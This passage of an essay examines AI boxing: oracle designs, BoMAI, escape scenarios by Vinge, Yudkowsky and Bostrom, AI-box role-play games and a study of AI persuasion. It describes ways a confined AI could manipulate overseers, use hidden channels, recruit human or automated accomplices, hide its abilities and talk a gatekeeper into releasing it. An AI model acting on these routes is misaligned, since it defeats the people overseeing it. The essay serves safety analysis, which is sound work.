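If running T harms nobody, the new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. Checking the new program for harm would therefore determine whether T halts on I, for every T and I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the harm-checker cannot exist. A containment procedure that stopped every harmful program and let every harmless one run would also have to solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either.

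The proof leaves open the possibility of containing a particular AI. A very similar proof shows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output the letter B. But an engineer can still guarantee that the four-answer box never outputs B by disconnecting that key, without examining the program.

Engineers can also use a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program will stop if it goes once through a list of 50 questions and spends a fixed number of calculations on each. The checker will reject some harmless programs, but this is possible because the theorem only rules out a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. The box can also stop a program after an hour, whether or not it would have stopped by itself.

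Harm is harder to exclude than the letter B, which can be blocked by disconnecting a key. A proof about a program needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, such as "this program never writes to the network". Nobody has stated "no reader will come to harm through these answers" as exactly, and doing so would require describing the readers as well as the program. This difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were solvable, and it is a more serious obstacle to boxing than the halting problem is.

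### Oracles that gain nothing by manipulation

Other designs try to give the system nothing to gain from harmful effects, so nobody has to recognise every harmful output. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle combines a short list of permitted answers with a reward that depends only on the current answer. For example, people might give it ten candidate drugs, ask which will do best in a trial, and reward it according to the result.

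The design assumes that people are willing to accept the consequences of any of the ten answers, and that the system pursues only one reward at a time. The drawback is that people must come up with the candidate drugs themselves, because the oracle cannot suggest an eleventh. Its answer carries at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3.

The reward rule is meant to stop short answers from adding up to a long plan, and it works if the system has the aim its designers specified. But developers who train a system with rewards do not set its aims directly, and only experiments can show whether rewarding answers individually produces a system that treats each one as a separate goal.

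The counterfactual oracle can give much longer answers, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads them. Let ε be the probability that an answer goes unread, and let S(a) be the expected score of answer a when that happens. Answers that people read earn nothing, so the expected reward is

ε · S(a) + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε · S(a)

The best answer is therefore the one with the highest S(a), whatever the value of ε and however a reader would react.

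Suppose a company uses such an oracle to forecast next year's sales, with ε set at 1%. One time in a hundred, a computer hides the forecast from everyone and scores it against the actual figures a year later. The rest of the time, the company reads it. The oracle has no information about which will happen when it answers, so its best strategy is always to give the forecast that would score well if nobody read it.

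This depends heavily on the zero being final. With ε at 1%, even a perfect forecast has an expected reward of 0.01. If a manipulative message had slightly more than a 1% chance of getting a reader to replace the zero with a full score, it would have a higher expected reward than the forecast. The system shuts down before anyone reads the answer to prevent this.

The company also gets no forecast one time in a hundred, and the forecasts it does get describe a year in which nobody read them. If a forecast predicts bankruptcy, the managers will presumably change course, and the prediction will turn out wrong. The forecast can still serve as a warning, but it doesn't tell the company what will happen after it acts on that warning.

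A more serious objection is that an answer can manipulate people even if the oracle has nothing to gain from it. If someone asks for the text of next year's most popular political speech, the most accurate answer may be highly persuasive because the real speech will be. The designers can reasonably reply that people should not ask for such texts, but safety then depends on which questions people ask as well as on the oracle's incentives.

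### A boxed agent with a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that can write any text up to a fixed length. It is "myopic" because it tries to maximise only the reward from its current session. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, reads the agent's text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the session, and the agent gets zero reward for every remaining step.

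The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the session is over. By then, all the rewards the agent is pursuing are fixed, so gaining power outside cannot increase them. The output space can therefore be very large, unlike in simple boxing.

But the agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it could get this wrong. Its experience may fit two explanations equally well: the reward is the number the operator enters, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Under the second explanation, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting something in the outside world that later alters the memory.

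Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this through the way the agent weighs explanations. Each explanation is a program that simulates the world, and its initial weight includes the factor

β^Space, with 0 < β < 1

Space measures the memory that the program needs during a session. When β is small, programs that need a lot of memory start with a much lower weight. A program can save memory by treating the outside world as unchanging until the door opens, and an agent that plans with such a program predicts no benefit from changing anything outside.

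Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless explanations approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate dangerous explanation needs more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, they compared neural networks that did well on ten simulated control tasks. The widest layers ranged from 8 units, for a task with 3 variables, to 1,600 units, for a task with 24. The comparison shows that larger environments tend to need larger models, but it does not test the more specific assumption, which concerns the same room with and without an outside world. They do not claim to have settled that question.

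Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor sometimes takes over for a whole session, with a probability that rises with how much the agent expects to learn, so this happens often at first and less as the agent learns. Nobody could run BoMAI as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope practical systems could eventually borrow its design.

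The room would also be expensive, though Cohen and colleagues put the cost within the budget of a nation or a large company. In their plan, the operator sits in a glass box inside a near-vacuum, surrounded by concrete, a second near-vacuum, more concrete and a Faraday cage, and enters text by blocking laser beams. Explosives destroy the installation if the pressure in either vacuum rises without authorisation. Even with these measures, they argue only that the operator could send no more than a chosen number of bits to the outside during a session, which is again a limit on capacity.

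Another drawback is that the answers may be convincing but wrong. The operator rewards answers that seem good, so the agent has a reason to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later session for the best argument against its earlier proposal. That is plausible for a flawed mathematical argument, where the mistake wastes time. It is less reassuring if the operator leaves the room and builds a faulty machine, which could hurt people even though the agent had nothing to gain from the harm.

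The agent might also threaten the operator with a disaster in the outside world to get a higher reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could avoid the disaster by doing nothing after leaving. This defense works if the operator can tell which later actions would be harmless, or can accept taking none.

The safety guarantee applies only eventually, and the agent could do damage before then. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the proposal, lists prizes for the best objections. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for pointing out that a fairly short program might simulate aliens who predict the agent's observations accurately. The aliens could have their own aims and predict honestly until a false prediction served them better. If the agent favoured that program early on, it would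 base its plans on predictions the aliens had chosen.

Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. They think the agent will learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, though they admit that the argument is informal. The argument suits an agent that starts out ignorant and learns about the outside world only indirectly, from inside the room. A language model would already know a great deal about the outside world before it learned what opening the door does.

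## The early escape scenarios and the outside accomplice

Long before anyone trained a language model, people wrote essays and stories about how much a boxed mind could learn about the outside world and what it could do with that knowledge. Between 1993 and 2014, three writers described how a confined machine might get out. In all three accounts, somebody or something outside the box did what the machine could not do itself.

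### A prisoner who thinks faster than the jailers

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The text of his talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), replies to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and posed a threat, but thought people could build rules into them or confine them physically, and then safely examine and use their results.

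Vinge saw this as a more cautious version of an idea from the 1960s. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vinge argues against physical confinement by asking you to imagine being a prisoner in your own house, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge has little doubt that over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". In a later version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner instead comes up with "a way to escape".

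The earlier wording makes the better argument. The advice leaves through a channel the masters opened, and they act on it because they want it. They can be right that the advice is good and still miss one of its effects. The later wording, "a way to escape", could also mean a loose window, and the masters could respond to that by building a stronger house.

At a millionfold difference in speed, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds outside. If the four-answer box held such a mind and spread its 50 answers evenly over the day, the mind would have about 55 years to think between answers. Each answer would still carry only 2 bits, so the speed doesn't increase the channel's capacity. It does strengthen premise 4, because it gives the system longer to work out the effects of an output.

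The prisoner's speed does not make its masters act faster. If they need a month to build what its advice describes, the prisoner experiences a wait of more than 80,000 years. Vinge expected a merely fast mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, so an escape that needed a year of construction could easily take longer than the prisoner would last.

Vinge called this kind of mind "weakly superhuman" to distinguish it from one that thinks better as well as faster. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. The prisoner in the house is a human being with a great deal of extra time, so the scenario assumes little, but it leaves open whether extra time is enough.

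Drexler's other method was to give the machine rules. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. This prediction about the people who build AI also applies to boxes, since a box makes a system less useful too.

### Molecules by post

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the receivers a much larger part. In the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that learns to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make DNA to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine,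 which builds better ones, until the AI has a fast way of acting on the physical world.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take a week once the AI had mastered protein design. If the AI thought a million times faster than a human, a week would give it the equivalent of about 19,000 years of human thinking time.

The AI in this scenario has email from the beginning, so it is not in a box. Bostrom, who retells the scenario in *Superintelligence*, notes that a confined machine would first have to persuade someone to give it a connection or break through to one. The scenario adds to the argument an estimate of how much an AI might accomplish through a single connection. The laboratories, the courier and the person with the vials do nearly all the physical work, much as Mendibil and the publisher did for Bauby. They do it through services that anyone can buy.

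Yudkowsky presented the details as what one person could think up, and expected a faster mind to find something better. The general claim is that an AI would combine its capabilities, as an intruder combines several minor flaws in a computer system to gain full control, and would switch to another path whenever one was blocked. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

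### A civilisation in the box

In the short story *That Alien Message*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky puts humans in the machine's place. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as bits. The changes stop after about a month and a half, and 4,194,304 bits.

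Analysts notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and that the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups. The message is therefore a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell (32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304). After years of study, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a flat image of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Researchers show bright students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from.

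Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but doesn't fit any of the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the movements speed up and slow down, which forces a major revision. By the fifth grid, people know roughly what to expect.

The senders turn out to be slow, tentacled beings who run the human world as a simulation and are trying to teach its inhabitants the word "rock". The humans conclude that the senders are not very bright and decide to hide how much they have understood. A million years pass before the senders explain how to signal back. The humans then study the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide access to their network, break into computers on it and read a few of their physics papers. They send laboratories hidden messages, which the captured computers decode, and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix the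 contents of some vials. The mixture produces molecular machines, as in the chapter.

This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, a speed ratio of about 6 × 10¹⁰, which is about 60,000 times the ratio in Vinge's essay. One second outside is about 1,900 years inside. The century that the humans spend on protein chemistry takes about a twentieth of a second outside, while Vinge's prisoner would need about 53 minutes of outside time for the same work.

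The story bears on Chalmers's suggestion that a box should keep information from getting in. The pictures that the senders think are harmless reveal the physics of their world, and the language lessons help the humans understand the senders' minds. The senders also make escape easier in ways that real overseers need not copy. They open a return channel and grant network access on request. *That Alien Message* also assumes that they never look at what their simulated people say to one another, although the humans plot entirely inside the senders' computer. Overseers who read even a sample of those conversations might have ended the conspiracy in the first century, though developers may not be able to read an AI's plans as easily.

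### A transmitter that nobody installed

In 2014, Bostrom added the scenario of a computer that uses its own processors to send radio signals, which a Faraday cage around the computer is meant to block. An experiment with evolved hardware had already shown that a circuit could evolve to use radio signals its designers had not planned for. Bostrom was struck by how easily a designer could have overlooked the need for the cage, and he thought each such flaw should make people less confident in the next design that looks foolproof.

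That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain. A good barrier can also block routes that nobody has thought of. For example, a Faraday cage weakens all radio signals in the range it was built for, however they are produced.

A transmitter also achieves little without a receiver that can decode the signal. Security researchers have since made an ordinary computer with no radio equipment transmit on mobile-phone frequencies by controlling how it used its memory. They needed a nearby phone to pick up the signal, and they had to modify the phone first because an unmodified one would have treated the signal as interference.

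The overseers themselves are the receivers for some of Bostrom's other channels. People who study a machine see its power consumption, its memory use and whatever traces it leaves after they shut it down. A machine that expected to be studied could "malfunction" in whichever way made its owners most likely to switch it on again or build a successor with similar goals. The overseers would be acting on evidence they had collected themselves, without knowing it was a message.

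Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence would probably need only an ordinary screen and one easily influenced person reading it. He thought that its power would lie in its intelligence, and that one person could do the physical work it needed in the early stages.

### Four kinds of accomplice

How much a boxed system has to send depends on who is helping it. A willing human accomplice knows where the message comes from and wants to act on it, so they can look for signals in unlikely places, put up with errors and guess what is missing. If the accomplice and the system share a list of 1,000 prepared instructions, choosing one takes about 10 bits. The four-answer box could send that in two days, even when its slack is only 5 bits a day.

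But the AI and its accomplice have to share the list first. This was no obstacle in Lampson's confinement problem, because the owner who wanted the data had supplied the program and could build a code into it in advance. A boxed AI usually has no such partner. A willing accomplice is therefore most dangerous if he or she worked with the system before it was boxed, or can still talk to it. A gatekeeper who changes sides is a special case, because he or she can open the box. Yudkowsky tested that case through role-play.

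A deceived human does not know what the help is for. The helper in *That Alien Message* has a plausible story and a large payment, and sees nothing odd in mixing a few vials. Deception needs many more bits than a code does, because the system has to supply the story. A 300-word letter has about 1,500 characters, even without the spaces, and the four-answer box would need ten weeks at full capacity to send it. At only 5 bits of slack a day, it would need almost four years.

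Slack is also of little use here, because a person who doesn't know there is a message won't decode it. The letter has to be written openly, so the overseers can read it too. Yudkowsky's humans avoid this difficulty by using captured computers outside the box to turn their hidden messages into ordinary ones. Without such a machine, the system has to deceive the overseers with the same words that deceive the helper, or deceive only the overseers, as Vinge's prisoner does.

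An AI does not need a cover story to use an automated service. A laboratory that takes orders by email requires a valid order and a payment, and may never ask what the customer intends. DNA has an alphabet of four letters, so the four-answer box could spell out the gene for a protein of 300 amino acids (900 letters) in 18 days. This would have no effect, because nobody forwards the box's answers to a DNA laboratory. Services are the easiest accomplices to exclude from a box, since the overseers only have to leave them unconnected, but they are among the most useful to a system once somebody connects them. Their owners can also programme them to refuse certain orders regardless of anyone's mood.

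None of the early scenarios gives another AI a leading role, although Armstrong and O'Rorke's pair of colluding oracles comes close. An AI that reads the boxed system's outputs has an advantage over a human helper if the two AIs are copies of the same model. Each can predict how the other would interpret an odd choice of words, so they may not need to agree on a code beforehand. Depending on its goals, the copy reading the outputs might just as well report what it finds, so an overseer who uses one AI to check another faces the problem of premise 5 with both AIs.

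### What the scenarios require

The scenarios differ a good deal in what they take for granted.

| Scenario | Speed compared with people outside | Knowledge of the outside | Receiver | Time unobserved | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prisoner | 10⁶ | What the masters want and how they will use advice | The masters themselves | Years inside, minutes outside, to plan | Freedom |
| Yudkowsky's postal order | About 10⁶ | Protein chemistry, laboratories, human weaknesses | Laboratories and one person | About a week | Matter and means for some other goal |
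| *That Alien Message* | 6 × 10¹⁰ | Physics from the grids, then psychology and networks | Captured computers, laboratories, a paid helper | Three days outside | Escape from careless and powerful keepers |
| Bostrom's transmitter | Not specified | Electronics, and which devices are in range | A radio receiver or other device | Long enough to find a signal that works | Access, as a means to some other goal |

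Speed is the least essential entry. A slower system can compensate by taking more time if nobody is watching closely, or by starting with the knowledge it needs. Today's language models learn about laboratories, networks and human weaknesses in training, so they would not need centuries to infer from pictures that these exist. But every row includes a receiver, and none of the scenarios works without one.

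Time unobserved matters because some steps are private and others are exposed. If a plan for a protein fails in the system's own calculations, the system has lost only time. A clumsy attempt to recruit a helper may end with someone pulling the plug. Suppose that each exposed attempt succeeds with probability s, alerts the overseers with probability d, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If the system can keep trying and the odds stay the same, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is

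s / (s + d)

With s at 5% and d at 1%, the system succeeds about 83% of the time. If better monitoring raises d to 20%, the system's overall chance of success falls to 20%, even though each attempt is as likely to work as before. The same reasoning supports what Bostrom calls tripwires, which shut a system down at the first sign of trouble. One example is his "Ethernet port of Eden", a socket that looks like an internet connection but leads to an off-switch. Bostrom doubted that tripwires would contain a full superintelligence, because it might recognise them, but he recommended using them during development.

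### What a story can prove

Simple boxing is supposed to work for any AI, so a critic can refute it with a single escape that could really happen, and can imagine an AI as capable as they like. A story can therefore refute simple boxing if every step in it is possible.

By that standard, Vinge's few sentences do better than Yudkowsky's much more detailed scenarios. Clients quite often follow advice that has effects they don't foresee. Nobody has yet mixed a few vials and produced a molecular machine that builds better machines on request. Computers have become good at predicting how a given protein folds, which looked like a major obstacle in 2008, but designing a set of proteins that assemble into a programmable factory is a much larger task. The postal scenario is still a reason to ask what each receiver could do, but it does not establish that this particular route exists.

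A story cannot show that an escape is likely. Its writer picks one course of events from many possible ones, and readers cannot tell how many boxed systems would have failed at the second step. Bostrom warned his readers not to focus on the details, which he called unknowable and offered only as illustration.

Vivid detail can also lead readers to the opposite conclusion from the one the writer intends. A reader who finds a flaw in the plan with the vials may conclude that boxes are safe, even though the flaw shows only that one example fails.

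### Does the writer assume the conclusion?

Critics of these scenarios can fairly say that the machine wins because the writer has given it everything it needs. In *That Alien Message*, the people in the box are brilliant and united, they have half a billion years, and their keepers are both slow and unintelligent. *Superintelligence* goes further by stipulating that the machine will not adopt any plan so stupid that people today can foresee how it would fail. Under that rule, finding a flaw in a plan shows only that the machine would choose a different one. The details of the box add nothing to the argument if the machine wins regardless of them.

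The machine in these scenarios is also good at strategy, persuasion, chemistry and breaking into computers all at once, and it hides these abilities until it is ready. A real system might be excellent at chemistry but poor at hiding its intentions, in which case its overseers would have a chance to respond before it developed the other abilities.

Even high intelligence might not bring the power that the scenarios give it. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular advantage over other animals. Davis answered that Bostrom had ignored the much larger increase that came before it. If brains grew for a very long time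 without producing such an advantage, then intelligence probably needs other things to bring power, and a machine in a box lacks several that humans had, including hands.

Bostrom's outside accomplice is a partial answer. A boxed machine does not have to repeat humanity's technological development, because the civilisation outside has already built laboratories and factories. But the machine must get somebody to use them on its behalf, so the answer depends on how well the accomplice carries out the work.

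Yudkowsky defended generous assumptions about an AI's abilities as good engineering. He argued that treating the AI as if it had magic exposes bad designs, and that a design that would hurt people if the AI were all-powerful is wrong even if the AI turns out to be weaker. Engineers similarly design bridges for loads they may never carry, without predicting that those loads will occur. The argument is convincing as a rule for designing an AI's goals, but it is harder to follow for boxes, because no box would pass and developers would still have to decide which systems to run in the boxes they can build.

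### Thought and experiment

Yudkowsky wrote the story of the grids to make a point about evidence. He claimed that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory evidence efficiently. In his example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might not prefer it to Newton's theory.

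This claim annoyed enough people that in April 2023 someone posted an investigation of it on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's ideas are widely discussed. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. At the Earth's surface, general relativity typically changes Newton's predictions by something like one part in a billion, which over two centimetres is less than the width of an atom. No webcam can record a difference that small, so the three frames are equally good evidence for both theories, and only a preference for simpler or more elegant equations could favour one over the other.

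*That Alien Message* states the principle behind this objection. Yudkowsky writes that a bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He argues that people badly underestimate how much can be learned within these limits, and the grids illustrate this well. But the limits also mean that a system can't learn whether something is true from data that would look the same either way, however long it thinks.

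Escaping takes more than having the right theory on a list. Making a vial of proteins assemble correctly at the first attempt requires knowing which theory is right, along with many measured quantities. Chemists and biologists get these from experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. A mind at Vinge's speed would experience a wait of more than 2,700 years for one result from a cell culture that takes a day to grow.

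The story supports this point more than its moral suggests, since the humans read the senders' physics papers before they design anything. They learn far more from the experiments than the senders did, but they still need someone to have done them. A defender of the scenarios can reply that a modern AI starts with millions of such papers and could order further experiments from the same laboratories it plans to use. Both replies are reasonable, but the second adds exposed steps, because each round of trial and error at a laboratory gives the AI's overseers another chance to wonder what the orders are for.

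### More steps and more routes

A sequence of events is never more likely than its least likely step, and it is usually much less likely. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has about a 33% chance of success. If each step has a 50% chance, the plan has about a 3% chance. Readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every uncertain detail makes the story less probable.

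The standard reply is that the machine needs only one of many routes to work. If there were 100 independent routes, each with a 3% chance, at least one would work about 95% of the time. Yudkowsky's comparison with combining weak flaws is the same argument, and defenders in computer security often do lose this way.

The calculation relies on a weak assumption, that the routes are independent. Every route requires the system to have a goal that its overseers would refuse to allow, and to understand the outside world well enough to plan for it. If a given system has only a 10% chance of meeting both conditions, its overall chance of escape cannot exceed 10%, however many routes there are. The system also cannot always try the routes one after another, because a failure on the first may lead the overseers to close the rest. A long list of routes is a good reason to doubt that a box can contain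 a capable system with bad aims, but it does not make such a system more likely to exist.

### The quiz show

Yudkowsky returned to these objections in 2024, in a dialogue he drafted for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but left out of the book. The dialogue is a quiz show in which a sceptic and a veteran have to guess what a superintelligence could do.

The sceptic thinks it is absurd that the AI could read a device's secret key by pointing a video camera at the power light. The host replies that human researchers have already done it. In one variant of the smart-card attack, they recovered a 378-bit key from a phone by filming the light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub.

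A superintelligence could write to a certain part of the memory even if its program came with a valid proof that it never would. The proof assumes that the memory chips behave as their designers intended, but researchers have found patterns of use that disturb neighbouring cells. The proof is still valid, but only for an idealised chip. Formal guarantees for boxed agents are limited in the same way, since they too begin with assumptions about the hardware and the room.

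The dialogue allows that some things are impossible. Asked whether a superintelligence could travel between the stars much faster than light, the old hand says no, because physics forbids it and other civilisations would otherwise have filled the universe already. Asked whether tiny self-copying factories can exist, the old hand points to algae, which are only about a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight and can copy themselves in hours. This example is a good answer to anyone who thinks such machines violate a law of nature. It gives less support to the vials scenario, because evolution took billions of years of trial and error in the physical world to produce algae.

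The old hand explains that almost none of these examples is about superintelligence. They show what people have managed from very restricted starting positions, and are meant to break the habit of calling something impossible because no method comes to mind immediately.

They succeed at that, and the habit is real. But Yudkowsky chose the examples because the tricks had worked, so we can learn little from them about how often such attempts succeed. The researchers also had advantages that a boxed system would lack. They could buy the devices, take them apart and try again after every failure, and they set up a receiver themselves where they needed one. Recovering the filmed key took about an hour of continuous use and a camera that the attackers controlled, and somebody would have to give a boxed AI that camera for it to do the same.

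The last question is what a superintelligence could achieve just by talking to a person. A sceptic may insist that people are stubborn and can always refuse. Someone more familiar with the problem may answer that a clever enough speaker could exploit that stubbornness, for example by convincing the sceptic that it is safe to keep listening. Neither can settle this by argument, but people can test a weaker version of the question by having one person play the machine and another guard the box.

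## Role-played escapes and tests of AI persuasion

Yudkowsky first ran this kind of test in March 2002. Two people exchange typed messages, one playing an AI in a box and the other playing the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* sets out the usual rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours, and wins by not typing "you are out" in that time.

The game was a reply to people who planned to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly. They could not imagine anything it might say that would persuade them against their will. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that he wanted the game to show that they were wrong.

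### What the rules allow

*AI-box experiment*, a wiki article on the game, quotes more of Yudkowsky's rules. The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything inside the story, but may not bribe or threaten the real person. They can agree to pay the gatekeeper a sum if the gatekeeper does not release the AI. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the phrase does not count.

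The AI player also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complete blueprint for a molecular factory, even though a real AI could use one to get out. The game therefore leaves out escape through helpful advice, the route described in Vinge's essay. It tests only whether the AI player can talk the gatekeeper into opening the box on purpose, which is presumably harder.

Gatekeepers have most of the advantages. They can lie, ignore every argument, or step out of the role and remember that it is a game. Yudkowsky's rules even let them answer "k" to everything while reading Facebook. In the 2013 report *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player known as Tuxedage banned both habits because they spoiled the exercise.

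Players keep the conversation secret unless both agree to release it. Yudkowsky did not want people to read a transcript and decide that the argument would never have worked on them. His worry is reasonable because an AI player can tailor arguments to a particular opponent. But secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether the winning argument would work outside a game. For example, the wiki article lists the argument that a win for the AI player would draw useful attention to the dangers of AI, which would not work outside a game.

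### Who won

Yudkowsky won both of his games in 2002. He would have had to pay $10 if he had lost one and $20 if he had lost the other. Later, people offered him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times. According to Bloom and Multicore, Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. They report that both men won many games but not all, and don't say how many Corwin won. A commenter on Tuxedage's report recalled what seems to be the same series, and thought that everyone had let the AI out except one woman who considered the whole field immoral. That would make 25 wins, but the commenter called the memory "extremely fallible".

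Tuxedage had played four games as the AI by September 2013 and won one. After that win, Tuxedage wrote that gatekeepers should win by default, and that AI players had lost nearly all of the many games played up to then. Tuxedage played the third and fourth games against the highest bidders, to find out whether the win had been skill or luck. Neither gatekeeper let the AI out. One of these two games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. By the end of the year Tuxedage had won two more games, for a record of three wins and three losses.

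Some AI-box conversations are public. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes most of the log of a win, published with the gatekeeper's consent. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists the log of another game, between the players MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

No one can work out a success rate from these games because players choose whether to take part and whether to report the result. A surprising win is also more interesting to report than two hours of refusal.

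### What a win is worth

Before the game, pinkgothic's gatekeeper put his chance of losing at 0%. He gave a real boxed AI a 25% chance of persuading him to release it and an 80% chance of persuading the average person. He then let pinkgothic out. One such case is enough to show that people can misjudge how well they would resist persuasion, which was Yudkowsky's original point. It also counts against any safety plan that relies on a guard's confidence.

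The published log drew the reaction that Yudkowsky had predicted. One reader wrote that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI, but thought that somebody would once people were talking with a being that seemed conscious and not obviously evil.

The wins are weaker evidence about guards who have something to lose. The gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason to win, and he still favoured boxing where it made sense. Russell Wallace, who won as gatekeeper in one of the later games, seriously considered whether to release the AI, but said that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

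Defenders of the game reply that if an ordinary person can talk a gatekeeper into letting them out in two hours, a much more capable system should be able to do so too. This is a sound argument about ability, provided that the system is at least as persuasive as the human players were. It does not set a lower bound on how often real boxes would fail, because a real guard would be in a different situation from a player and could lose a job, or much more, by giving in.

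Some of the differences favour the AI. A real system could offer actual benefits, such as a treatment for a guard's sick child, and the guard would have to refuse for years instead of two hours. If the guard had one conversation a day with the AI, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making the guard give in, the AI would have about a 31% chance of getting out within a year.

### Measuring persuasion by AI

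Researchers no longer have to rely on role-play to test whether AI systems persuade as well as people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four randomised experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

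The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned after being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

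| Persuaders | Number | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans. This result supplies the premise that the lower-bound argument needed, at least for short political conversations in text. A boxed AI would not need to be superintelligent to argue better than the amateurs who won the role-played games.

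The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims very closely predicted the size of the effect. False claims worked about as well as true ones. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false, which suggests that a gatekeeper's suspicions would be a poor guide to whether an AI was lying.

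When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month.

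The fading of persuasion is less reassuring for boxes than for elections, because a gatekeeper has to agree only once. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper whom Tuxedage beat, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, but with a real AI that would have been too late. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a loss, said they would respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and asking other smart people. Waiting overnight may not help much if over a third of the persuasive effect can last a month. Asking people who have not spoken with the AI would probably help more.

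### When the subject rarely comes up

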